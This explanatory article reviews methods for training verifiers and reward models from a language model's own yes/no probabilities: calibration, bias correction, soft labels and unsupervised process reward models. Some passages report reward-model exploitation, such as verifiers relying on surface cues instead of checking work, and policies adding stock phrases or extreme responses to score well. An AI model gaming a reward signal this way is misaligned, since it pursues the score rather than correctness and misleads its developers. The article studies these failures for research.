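# Training a verifier on a language model's own yes/no judgements

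## Verifiers, training labels and the yes/no score

A verifier is a model that takes a question and a proposed answer and returns a score for how likely the answer is to be correct. Developers of language models usually train verifiers on answers checked against known solutions. For the many tasks without known solutions, a developer can instead ask a language model whether each answer is correct and use the probability the model assigns to "yes" as the training label. Producing these labels requires only computing time, so a developer can generate them in almost any quantity. How closely the labels match the answers' actual correctness varies considerably between tasks and models.

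The method involves up to three models. The generator is the language model that writes the candidate answers. The judge is the model that the developer asks whether an answer is correct; in self-judgement, the generator is also the judge. The verifier is a separate model, or an extra output layer on an existing one, trained to score answers for correctness.

### What a verifier is for

The simplest way to use a verifier is to have it choose between answers. The generator writes N answers to one question, the verifier scores them all, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Researchers call this best-of-N selection. It does not change the generator, and it can only help if at least one of the N answers is right.

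A verifier can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model produces answers, receives a number for each, and shifts towards the kind of answer that earned high numbers. A generator in the course of such training goes by the name of policy. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe a widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, and the algorithm turns each reward r_i into an advantage:

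A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the verifier gives four answers the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.30. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of roughly 1.15, 0.82, −0.82 and −1.15. Training makes the first two answers more likely and the other two less likely. Adding 0.05 to all four scores would not change the advantages, because they depend only on how the scores compare within the group.

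### Labels from known solutions

The usual recipe for training a verifier comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, a 2021 paper by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI. They collected GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 grade-school maths problems with solutions. They trained a generator for only two passes over the training problems, because its solutions became too similar with more. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem. They labelled a solution correct if its final answer matched the known one, and incorrect otherwise. They trained the verifier on these labels, using a language model with a small added output that gives a score after every token (a word or piece of a word). At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions to each new problem and the verifier picked one. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier did slightly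 better than a 175-billion-parameter model without one, but the verifier didn't help when there were few training problems.

These labels were accurate about the final answer but ignored the reasoning, so a solution that reached the right number through faulty reasoning was labelled "correct". Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifier often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking solutions, because a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. When they let the verifier choose among more solutions, accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates and then fell. They attributed the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier mistakenly scores highly, which a wider search is more likely to find. These results suggest that a verifier can learn shortcuts even when its labels are based on known answers.

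*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) repeated the procedure in rounds. Earlier methods had improved generators by training them on their own correct solutions, and had discarded the incorrect ones. V-STaR used both to train the verifier. In each of three rounds, the generator wrote 16 solutions per problem, which were checked against known answers (for maths) or test cases (for code). The correct ones were added to the generator's next training set, so the wrong solutions in later rounds came from a better generator and were harder to spot. The verifier trained on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect, and learned to give the correct one the higher likelihood. Test accuracy was 4 to 17 percentage points higher than with existing methods.

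The recipe is still in use. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) describes a verifier that gives a confidence at every token of a solution, with training targets that come from the final outcome alone. The target at token t of T is 0.5 + (y − 0.5)·t/T, where y is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. Halfway through, the target is 0.75 for a correct solution and 0.25 for an incorrect one. Computing these targets still requires a label saying whether each solution is correct.

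### Where such labels are missing

Creative writing, open-ended questions and long sequences of actions by software agents may have several acceptable outcomes, and Yang and colleagues point out that no automatic check can determine which outcomes are acceptable. Humans can grade them instead, but this takes more work as the outputs get longer. On tasks near the limit of expert ability, the graders may themselves need a model's help to find errors.

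Mathematical proofs are difficult to check automatically because they often have no final number to compare. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore began with human scores. They collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs, had a model write candidate proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them 0, 0.5 or 1. They trained a verifier on these scores and used it as the reward for a proof generator. As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and manual scoring took longer. In the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure replaced the mathematicians entirely.

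Labels for single steps are even scarcer. A process reward model scores every step of a solution instead of only the whole. Training one conventionally requires an expert to judge each step, as Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) attribute the common use of imperfect judges, both in training and in deployed systems, to the cost of reliable labels.

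### The yes/no score

Before a language model produces its next token, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Likelier tokens have larger logits. To turn logits into probabilities, the model exponentiates each one and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. A developer who wants a label gives the judge the question, the answer and a request to say whether the answer is correct, and reads off the logits of "yes" and "no" at the point where the reply would begin. The judge does not have to write anything. The yes/no score is the probability of "yes" divided by the total probability of "yes" and "no":

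s = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_yes − z_no)))

z_yes and z_no are the logits for "yes" and "no". The sum over the vocabulary appears in both probabilities and cancels, so s depends only on the difference between the logits. If z_yes = 2.0 and z_no = 0.5, the difference is 1.5, exp(−1.5) is about 0.223, and s = 1/1.223, or about 0.82.

Logits of 12.0 and 10.5 would also give 0.82. A judge that puts 82% of its probability on "yes" and 18% on "no" gets this score, and so does a judge that puts 0.82% on "yes", 0.18% on "no" and 99% on other first words. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases, and in the last one it is based on only 1% of the judge's probability.

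A language model's vocabulary contains several versions of each word, with and without a capital or a leading space. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) uses "True" and "False" instead of yes and no, and sums the exponentials over the versions of each word before taking the difference.

### Calibration and discrimination

A score can have good calibration without good discrimination, and vice versa. Calibration is how closely the scores, read as probabilities, match how often answers are correct. For example, about 80% of answers with a score near 0.8 should be right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect ranking.

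Consider two judges scoring the same four answers, two of them correct.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| First correct answer | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Second correct answer | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| First wrong answer | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Second wrong answer | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| AUROC | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Average score (half are correct) | 0.975 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.47 | 0.25 |

Judge A ranks the four answers perfectly but is badly overconfident. Judge B is perfectly calibrated on these answers, but its scores are useless for choosing between them. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. It reflects both ranking and calibration, and Judge B's is lower here.

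Judge A is ideal for best-of-N selection. Its usefulness as a source of training labels depends on how the developer uses its scores. Rounding them to 0 or 1 would mark all four answers as correct and leave the verifier no wrong answers to learn from.

The same split appears in real measurements. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained a 52-billion-parameter model on trivia to predict whether it would get a question right. On trivia, it reached an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151. On arithmetic, which that training did not include, the AUROC was higher, at 0.928, but the Brier score was worse, at 0.194. On subjects other than trivia, the predicted probabilities were often poorly calibrated, and mostly too low.

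Poor calibration is sometimes easy to fix. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, and that dividing their logits by 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. In the example above, the division shrinks the difference from 1.5 to 0.6 and the score from 0.82 to 0.65. It cannot change the order of any two scores or move a score across 0.5, so it would not correct Judge A's rounded labels. Finding the right constant also requires some answers already known to be right or wrong.

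Poor discrimination has no comparable fix, and a single AUROC can overstate how well a judge discriminates. If a test set mixes easy questions that the generator mostly gets right with hard ones it mostly gets wrong, a score that reflects only question difficulty will have a high AUROC. But that score won't help choose between two answers to the same question, which best-of-N selection and GRPO both require.

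### Three arrangements that share the word "self"

In much of the literature, "self-evaluation" and "self-verification" mean that a model judges its own samples. Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer a question and then asked the same model for the probability that its answer was true. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) uses a model's checks of its own solutions to decide which of them enter a fine-tuning dataset. A model may, however, judge its own work too leniently. When Shao and colleagues asked a generator to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when their separate verifier easily found flaws.

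Gadetsky and colleagues' method is "self"-training in another sense, because the model trains on its own scores of solutions it didn't write. The judge, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, scores solutions from PRM800K, an existing collection of step-by-step maths solutions, without the human labels. The same model, with a small set of added weights and a new output layer, then trains on those scores to become the verifier.

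The judge's verdict can also serve directly as the reward, without training a verifier. In *Self Rewarding Self Improvement*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a policy on verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect" from a frozen copy of the starting model, which had no reference answer. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had compared training a separate reward model on the judge's preferences with taking the reward straight from the judge. Their tasks included summarising, and the judge rated quality instead of correctness. They argued that a separate reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's answers drift away from the kind in the reward model's training data. With a judge of the same size in both versions, human raters preferred the summaries from the version with direct rewards 60% of the time. This counts against training a separate verifier,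 though a result about the quality of summaries may not carry over to correctness.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes training a model to judge its own solutions, but the labels come from reference answers, as in ordinary verifier training, rather than from the model's own judgements. Other methods use neither reference answers nor yes/no judgements. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) lists rewards based on majority vote among a model's answers, its confidence, and its entropy (how spread out its probabilities are).

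### What the label tracks

In all three arrangements, the training signal is only as good as the judge's verdicts, which can be right quite often without depending on whether the answer is correct. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that a judge with no reference answer scores how plausible an answer looks. How closely plausibility tracks correctness depends on the questions. When Phalod had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judge its own multiple-choice answers, its AUROC was 0.886 on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult reasoning questions, and 0.667 on TruthfulQA, whose questions play on common misconceptions.

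A self-label may track correctness or only something that accompanies it. Suppose that half of 100 answers are right, that 40 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones end with a final line set off from the rest, and that a judge outputs "yes" exactly when it finds such a line. It will judge 80 of the 100 answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.8, without having checked any of the work. A verifier trained on its labels can match them by detecting the line. A judge that did check the work but made a mistake one time in five would have the same accuracy and AUROC on those answers. The two judges' scores would differ only when the answers change, for instance when a generator starts to end every answer with such a line.

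## From yes/no logits to a trained verifier

A developer who turns a judge's logits into a trained verifier makes choices that can change an answer's label even when the judge and the answer stay the same. The developer samples answers, asks the judge about each one, adds up the probabilities of the different spellings of "yes" and of "no", and normalises the two totals. They then correct for any general lean towards either word, convert the scores to labels, discard uncertain cases and train the verifier. Finally, they test the verifier by comparing its scores with correctness labels on answers it has not seen.

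### Sampling answers and asking about them

A verifier learns from differences between answers, so the sampled answers need to vary. In *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) sampled four answers per question and removed duplicates. They also tried having the model write several answers in one reply, but those answers were worse. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) took responses from a model partway through its training with human feedback, because longer training makes responses less varied.

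The sampled answers should also resemble the ones the verifier will score later. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic used the same model to write the training responses and to initialize reinforcement learning. They suspected this would help because the policy's early responses would then look like the training data.

The developer then has to word the yes/no question. Ren and colleagues illustrate their method with a prompt that contains the original question, one answer and "Is the above answer correct?", followed by the options A) Yes and B) No. The score is the probability of the letter for "Yes". In their TruthfulQA experiments, however, they asked whether the answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe". A score from that prompt mixes four properties, so a correct answer can get a low score for being uninformative.

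The wording of the prompt can greatly affect how well a model judges answers. When Phalod had Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct check its own answers to TruthfulQA, the AUROC was 0.548 with a plain prompt and 0.620 with one that presented the task as an audit. *IPO* (Garg, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used separate prompts for chat, code, maths and safety. It tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is better, and measured how often the better response got the higher yes/no score. The average was 77.7% with matching prompts and 58.4% with randomly drawn ones. On maths, the figure fell from 56.2% to 21.5%. Guessing would give 50%, so with randomly drawn prompts the model usually scored the worse maths solution higher.

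A judge can also reason in writing before it gives a verdict. The judge in *ScalePRM* (2025) does this for each step of a solution, and its labels come from the written verdicts instead of the logits. Reasoning may improve the verdict, but it makes the probabilities less useful, because a judge that has just argued for one option puts nearly all its probability on that option. Garg and colleagues found that four models specialised in maths were worse at one-word verdicts than general models, and suspected that the maths models' training favoured long reasoning over a bare yes or no.

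### Whether the question adds information

The generator already assigns a probability to every answer it writes, which takes no extra computation. Ren and colleagues tested whether asking the model a yes/no question about the answer gives a better score than the answer's average log-probability per token. For each question, the system picked the sampled answer with the highest score. The researchers measured how often the chosen answer was good, and how well the score separated good chosen answers from bad ones across questions.

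| Model and task | Good answers chosen, by likelihood | Good answers chosen, by yes/no score | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, yes/no score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large, TruthfulQA | 52.8% | 59.1% | 0.501 | 0.738 |
| GPT-3, TruthfulQA | 67.2% | 67.8% | 0.421 | 0.485 |
| PaLM 2 Large, summaries of Reddit posts | 69.4% | 68.7% | 0.532 | 0.523 |

The yes/no score was clearly better in only one of the three settings. The results on summaries are hard to interpret because the quality labels came from a reward model that matched human ratings only 71% of the time.

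Ren and colleagues also tried listing all the sampled answers in one multiple-choice question. When several answers are right, they split the probability, so each one looks doubtful. With PaLM 2 on TruthfulQA, the multiple-choice score had an AUROC of 0.532. Adding a "none of the above" option and using its probability as a sign of doubt raised this to 0.726, close to the result from asking about one answer at a time. Ren and colleagues used their scores to decide when a system should decline to answer, but did not train a verifier on them.

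### Adding up the spellings

The score should count every spelling of "yes" and "no", as with Phalod's "True" and "False". *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) combines the versions with and without a leading space.

Omitting a spelling of "Yes" or "No" can reverse a label. Suppose the logits are 2.0 for "Yes", 1.0 for " Yes" with a leading space, 1.8 for "No" and 1.7 for " No" with a leading space. Using only the spellings without a space gives a score of exp(2.0) / (exp(2.0) + exp(1.8)), or 0.55. With all four spellings, the exponentials sum to 7.39 + 2.72 = 10.11 for yes and 6.05 + 5.47 = 11.52 for no, so the score is 10.11 / (10.11 + 11.52), or 0.47. A threshold of 0.5 would label the answer correct in the first case and incorrect in the second.

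Commercial interfaces can make this calculation impossible. When Ren and colleagues ran their tests, OpenAI's interface for GPT-3 returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. Variants of a single letter could take up all five, leaving no probabilities for the other options. Longer labels are also harder to score because they may span several tokens. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) describes scoring only the first token, such as "truth" for "truthful", on the assumption that no other label begins with it. "Yes" and "no" are normally single tokens, which is one reason to prefer them.

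### Correcting a general lean

Many language models accept too much invalid work when they act as judges. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rejection rate for invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also the lowest acceptance rate for valid feedback, 83.8%.

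Overall accuracy hides this problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepted 96% of valid items and rejected 25% of invalid ones would agree with the human experts on about 91% of items. But about two-thirds of the items it rejected would be valid, so most of the "invalid" examples used to train a verifier on its labels would be mislabelled.

This doesn't show that language models generally prefer the word "yes". People tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content, which survey researchers call "acquiescence bias", and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for the size of this effect in people. But on simple yes/no questions with equal numbers of each answer, Bhatt and Ivanova found a moderate lean towards "no" in all 12 language models they tested. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference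 over Probability Operators* (2026) reports strong leans towards "yes" in some models and towards "no" in others. A developer therefore has to measure the lean of the particular judge.

The simplest correction subtracts a constant b from the difference between the logits:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_yes − z_no − b)))

Here z_yes and z_no are the combined logits for all the spellings, and b is the average of z_yes − z_no over a set of answers, half of them correct. Judge A in the earlier example gave scores of 0.99 and 0.98 to two correct answers and 0.97 and 0.96 to two wrong ones. The corresponding logit differences are 4.60, 3.89, 3.48 and 3.18, which average 3.79. Subtracting this average from each difference gives scores of 0.69, 0.53, 0.42 and 0.35, and a threshold of 0.5 now labels all four answers correctly. The correction doesn't change the order of the answers, so it cannot help a judge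 that ranks wrong answers above right ones.

Several methods estimate the lean without labelled examples. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) introduced replacing the input with content-free text, such as "N/A", and treating any remaining preference as bias. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) uses random words from the dataset instead. Both methods can mislead when the model has to compare two parts of the input, as it does in questions about correctness. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a question and an answer that both read "N/A". The model may treat the answer as fitting the question because the two match, so the test itself creates a lean. *Batch Calibration* instead averages the model's scores over a batch of real, unlabelled inputs.

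Subtracting that average from self-labels would remove part of a legitimate preference if, for example, a generator gets 80% of its answers right, because a good judge should then say "yes" more often than "no". Bhatt and Ivanova avoided this by using labelled questions with equal numbers of each answer, and found that about 100 were usually enough. On a reading-comprehension dataset, their correction raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 59.0% to 87.9%. The version trained to follow instructions improved only from 86.6% to 88.7%.

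The constants rarely transfer between models, prompts or datasets. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. By this standard, 10% of transfers between models or between prompts succeeded, as did 22% of transfers between datasets. A developer who changes the judge or the prompt therefore needs to estimate b again.

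### Four kinds of label

Suppose the judge's scores for four answers to one question are 0.82, 0.74, 0.40 and 0.15. A developer can turn them into training data in several ways. In the table, f is the verifier's raw output for an answer, v = σ(f) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f)) is that output converted to a probability, y is a hard label and s is a soft label.

| Label type | Training data | Loss | Information discarded |
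|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, threshold 0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | −[y log v + (1 − y) log(1 − v)] | How far each score is from 0.5 |
| Soft | 0.82, 0.74, 0.40, 0.15 | −[s log v + (1 − s) log(1 − v)] | None of the score |
| Best against worst | The 0.82 answer ranks above the 0.15 answer | −log σ(f_best − f_worst) | The two middle answers, the size of the gap and the absolute scores |
| Filtered, dropping 0.3 to 0.7 | 1, 1 and 0; no label for the 0.40 answer | As for hard labels | The 0.40 answer, and how far the others are from 0.5 |

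The first two losses are cross-entropy, and their slope with respect to f is v minus the label. Suppose the verifier outputs 0.74 for the second answer, which equals its soft label. The slope of the soft loss is then zero, so this answer causes no further change. The hard label is 1, which gives a slope of −0.26, so training keeps pushing the output towards 1. Across many answers that the verifier represents similarly, the soft loss pulls its output towards their average self-label, which matters for the systematic label errors discussed later.

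Even a perfectly calibrated judge produces many wrong hard labels. For the four answers, the probabilities that the label is wrong are 0.18, 0.26, 0.40 and 0.15, which give an expected error rate of about 25%. Filtering removes the least certain label and lowers the expected error rate to about 20%.

If the judge is calibrated and its errors on the two answers are independent, there is only about a 3% chance (0.18 × 0.15) that the answer rated best is wrong and the one rated worst is right. But there is a 28% chance that both are right or both are wrong. The verifier can't learn correctness from such a pair, and may instead learn a surface feature such as length.

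Training on pairs works well when a judge's ranking is better than its calibration. Although Judge A's uncorrected scores all round to 1 and differ by only 0.03 as soft labels, pairing the highest-scored answer with the lowest-scored one still gives one correct answer and one wrong one. But the pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the verifier's outputs for two answers, so adding 5 to every output leaves the loss unchanged. The verifier can therefore rank answers to the same question, but it has no natural cut-off for accepting one.

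### Soft targets in Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* is an early and influential example of training a scoring model on another model's probabilities. The researchers wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmfulness. They gave a feedback model a conversation, two possible responses marked (A) and (B), and a written principle for choosing the less harmful one. For each comparison, they drew the principle at random from 16 they had written. They then normalised the model's probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)" to add up to 1 and used the results as training targets.

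The model that learned from these targets is a preference model, a model that scores responses by how good they are. Its training data comprised 182,831 comparisons labelled by the feedback model and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. As Kundu and colleagues explain for their follow-up work, the preference model scores each response separately, and cross-entropy training pushes the better response's score above the other's. If p is the judge's probability for (A), the loss with a soft target is:

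−[p log σ(f_A − f_B) + (1 − p) log σ(f_B − f_A)]

Soft targets gave much better results than rounding the probabilities to 0 or 1. The researchers suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated. The advantage disappeared when the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, since its probabilities were then nearly always close to 0 or 1. Restricting them to 20–80% helped slightly, and restricting them to 40–60% helped more.

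The loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores, f_A − f_B, equals log(p / (1 − p)). This gap is about 4.6 for a target of 0.99 but only 0.41 for a target of 0.60. With this restriction, the preference model still learns to score the preferred response higher, but it doesn't learn very large gaps. Without it, policies trained on the model's scores learned to give more extreme responses.

This is good evidence that soft targets can work, but the judge compared two responses for harmfulness and did not assess whether either was correct. The preference model was also trained on human data about helpfulness. Policies trained against it for too long still added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most responses to hostile prompts.

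### Pairs that train the generator

Garg and colleagues' method, Implicit Preference Optimization, uses the yes/no score itself. A model writes four responses to each instruction and judges each one with the prompt for its category. The highest-scoring response becomes the preferred member of a pair, and the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected member.

These pairs could train a verifier with the pairwise loss above, but Garg and colleagues used them to train the generator with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO replaces the verifier's output f with β log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)), where π(answer) and π₀(answer) are the answer's probabilities under the model being trained and the original model, and β is a constant. Training makes this ratio higher for the preferred answer than for the rejected one, and it doesn't produce a separate verifier.

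The yes/no score was far better for choosing pairs than a mark out of five from the same model. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, the better RewardBench response had the higher yes/no score 78% of the time, while it had the higher mark only 17% of the time. Much of this difference comes from ties, because the model often gave both responses the same mark. The yes/no score can take many more values, so it almost always ranks one response above the other, though the ranking may be wrong.

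Some RewardBench results are hard to explain by an ability to check answers. On maths pairs, the yes/no scores of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct were higher for the better solution 98% of the time, compared with only 55% for the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The gap suggests that the smaller model's scores may have depended on some difference between the solutions other than correctness.

The generator, Mistral-7B-Instruct, improved modestly, with its average over five benchmarks rising from 53.5 to 54.4. With pairs chosen by a trained reward model, the average was 53.1, and with pairs chosen by marks out of five, it was 48.0. Most of the improvement was on AlpacaEval, which compares responses for overall quality, while the score for following precise instructions fell slightly. Garg and colleagues ran each experiment once, with 4,000 instructions, so differences of a point or so may be due to chance.

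### Discarding uncertain cases

Filtering is appealing because labels near 0.5 are the most likely to be wrong. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) describes a version that trains a verifier on a few questions with known answers, then uses it to assess solutions to many unlabelled questions. A solution enters the generator's training set only if the verdict is "true" and the entropy of the verifier's output is below a cut-off. If the only two possible words have probabilities s and 1 − s, the entropy is −s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s). This equals 0.61 at both 0.3 and 0.7 and is higher in between, so dropping scores between 0.3 and 0.7 is the same as using an entropy cut-off of 0.61.

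Repeated verdicts can serve the same purpose. *Self-Verified Distillation* filters answers in three stages. The judge infers the question from the answer and compares it with the original, looks for factual or logical errors, and checks whether the answer is complete. Each stage runs several times, and an answer must pass every run. This can reject many good answers. With three runs per stage, a correct answer that passes each check 95% of the time would pass all nine only 63% of the time if the checks were independent. Repetition also won't remove a wrong answer if the judge misses the error on every run.

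After filtering, a verifier's training data still needs to include convincing wrong answers, whereas a generator can learn from accepted answers alone. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* describes giving the model equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers in each training batch and dropping questions with no correct answer. When the labels come from the model itself, a developer can only balance the model's verdicts, which may not match the true proportions of correct and incorrect answers.

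The choice of cut-offs also depends on the correction for lean. If b is 1.2, the scores 0.82, 0.74, 0.40 and 0.15 become 0.58, 0.46, 0.17 and 0.05. Dropping everything between 0.3 and 0.7 would then remove the two best answers and leave only two answers, both labelled "incorrect". A developer should therefore correct for lean before choosing cut-offs, then check how many answers with each label remain after filtering.

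### What kind of model to train

Adding an output layer to an existing model takes the least compute. The layer converts the model's hidden states (the internal numbers it computes for each token) into a score. If the generator's hidden states are already available, this adds very little computation. However, the layer can only use information that is easy to extract from those states, and it becomes unreliable if a developer later changes the model.

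A fine-tuned copy of the judge can adjust its internal processing as well as its output, and it starts with everything the judge learned in training. It takes about as much compute to run as the judge, so its advantage has to come from something other than saved compute. It can combine labels from many prompts, as the preference model in *Constitutional AI* did with its 16 principles, and it no longer depends on one prompt's wording. The training may also include ordinary text prediction. Hosseini and colleagues describe Cobbe and colleagues' verifier as learning to predict a solution's text and its correctness together.

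A small separate model is the natural choice when a system has to score hundreds of answers per question. It has less capacity to check difficult reasoning, so it may rely more on simple cues. But it won't share all the judge's weaknesses unless it learns them from the labels.

A verifier that resembles its judge may reproduce the judge's labels more easily. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compares two kinds of label for training a model to report its confidence: the share of repeated answers that were correct, and an estimate that a probe (a small predictor) reads from a model's hidden states. The share of correct answers tracked true accuracy more closely, but models trained on labels in the probe's order matched their labels better and were better calibrated on those questions. The paper's explanation is that a trained model can more easily learn what hidden states already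 encode, if the two models represent it similarly. By the same reasoning, a copy of the judge might reproduce the judge's mistakes more faithfully than an unrelated model.

### Labels from likelihoods instead of verdicts

Training labels can come from a model's own probabilities, without asking the model whether an answer is correct. *SelfJudge* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses such labels to train a verifier that speeds up text generation. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and a larger target model checks them together. The usual check rejects many harmless differences, such as "It's" for "It is". The verifier learns to recognise tokens that the system can safely accept.

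To label a proposed token z that would replace the target model's token y, they calculate:

[log P(z | earlier text) − log P(y | earlier text)] + [log P(later text | earlier text, z) − log P(later text | earlier text, y)]

The first part compares how likely the two tokens are at that point. The second measures whether the next 20 tokens of the original response remain as likely after the swap. If the total is above a threshold, the label is "acceptable". The verifier is a logistic regression on the target model's hidden states, trained on 69,432 such labels. In one timing test, the verifier took 0.02 of the 7.5 seconds, so an added output layer can take very little time.

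The labels worked reasonably well for this purpose. With Llama-3.1-8B as the target model, one setting raised the average number of tokens accepted per check on GSM8K from 9.1 to 11.3, while accuracy fell from 80.7% to 80.5%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the average rose from 4.4 to 6.4 and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 62.7%.

SelfJudge labels a token swap by whether it preserves the target model's original response, so a token that preserves a mistake can get a high score. Despite its name, the method never prompts the target model for a verdict. It does use some correctness labels, because Yoon and colleagues set the threshold using maths problems with known answers.

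### Testing on correctness labels

A developer needs some correctness labels to test whether the verifier works, even if training used none. The developer should not use the test questions to train the verifier, estimate the lean or choose thresholds. Splitting the data by question is safer than splitting it by answer, because a verifier that saw a test question in training could recognise it and remember which final answer the judge had accepted.

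Checking the self-labels before training is also useful. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compares a model's unsupervised verdicts on samples of 60 questions with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model that had access to the known answers. A sample of this size can reveal only large problems, because a measured accuracy of 80% would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction. Larger samples can take a lot of time to label when experts have to do it. Jain and colleagues estimate that annotating the feedback from five models took 200 hours of human work.

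The most informative test compares the verifier with the judge's raw scores on the same answers. It should include AUROC among answers to the same question and the false-positive rate, because overall accuracy can be high when few answers are wrong. Agreement with the judge's labels on new answers is a much weaker test. For example, if half of the test answers are wrong and the judge accepts 75% of those, a verifier that agrees with the judge on 95% of all answers must accept at least 65% of the wrong ones.

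## A step-by-step verifier trained without labels

A yes/no score for a whole answer doesn't show where a mistake is. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky and colleagues use the same kind of score to locate the first wrong step in a maths solution. The judge scores every position where the first error could be, and a verifier learns to predict the positions with high scores. Training this verifier, called uPRM, requires neither human step labels nor known final answers. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also avoids human step labels, but it gives every step in a solution the same label based on whether the final answer is correct, so it still requires known answers.

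### Scoring the position of the first error

The judge, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, receives a problem and its solution one step at a time and is prompted to reply "+" if a step is correct and "−" if it is wrong. Gadetsky and colleagues normalise the probabilities of the two markers to sum to 1, so p(+) is a yes/no score for a single step.

To score the possibility that the first error is at step j, they put "+" after every earlier step and "−" after step j, and leave out the rest of the solution. The score is:

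S(j) = log p_j(−) + the sum of log p_t(+) over all steps t before j

If there is no error, every marker is "+", and the score is the sum of log p_t(+) over the whole solution. Stopping at the first error avoids having to decide whether a later step is "correct" when it follows logically from a mistake.

Suppose a solution has three steps and p(+) is 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6.

| Possibility | Markers | Probability | Score |
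|---|---|---|---|
| First error at step 1 | − | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| First error at step 2 | + − | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | −0.46 |
| First error at step 3 | + + − | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108 | −2.23 |
| No error | + + + | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.162 | −1.82 |

The four probabilities add up to 1, and an error at step 2 is the most likely. The judge's input includes the earlier markers as well as the steps, so the 0.6 for step 3 is its probability of "+" when step 2 already has a "+".

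Multiplying the probabilities makes the result sensitive to the number of steps. If p(+) is 0.8 at every step, a seven-step solution has a 0.21 probability of no error, just above the 0.20 probability of an error at step 1. With eight steps, the probability of no error drops to 0.17, and an error at step 1 becomes the most likely outcome. A judge that puts p(+) slightly below 1 at every step will therefore tend to reject long solutions, even correct ones.

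### Scoring several solutions together

Gadetsky and colleagues improve on these scores by putting several marked solutions one after another in the same input. The joint score is the average of the individual scores, but the judge's probabilities for each solution also depend on the earlier solutions and their markers.

This uses in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a task from examples in their input. Accurate earlier markers serve as worked examples and should make accurate markers on the next solution more likely. Inaccurate markers are less likely to form a pattern that the judge can continue. Gadetsky and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models judge more reliably when they assess several items together.

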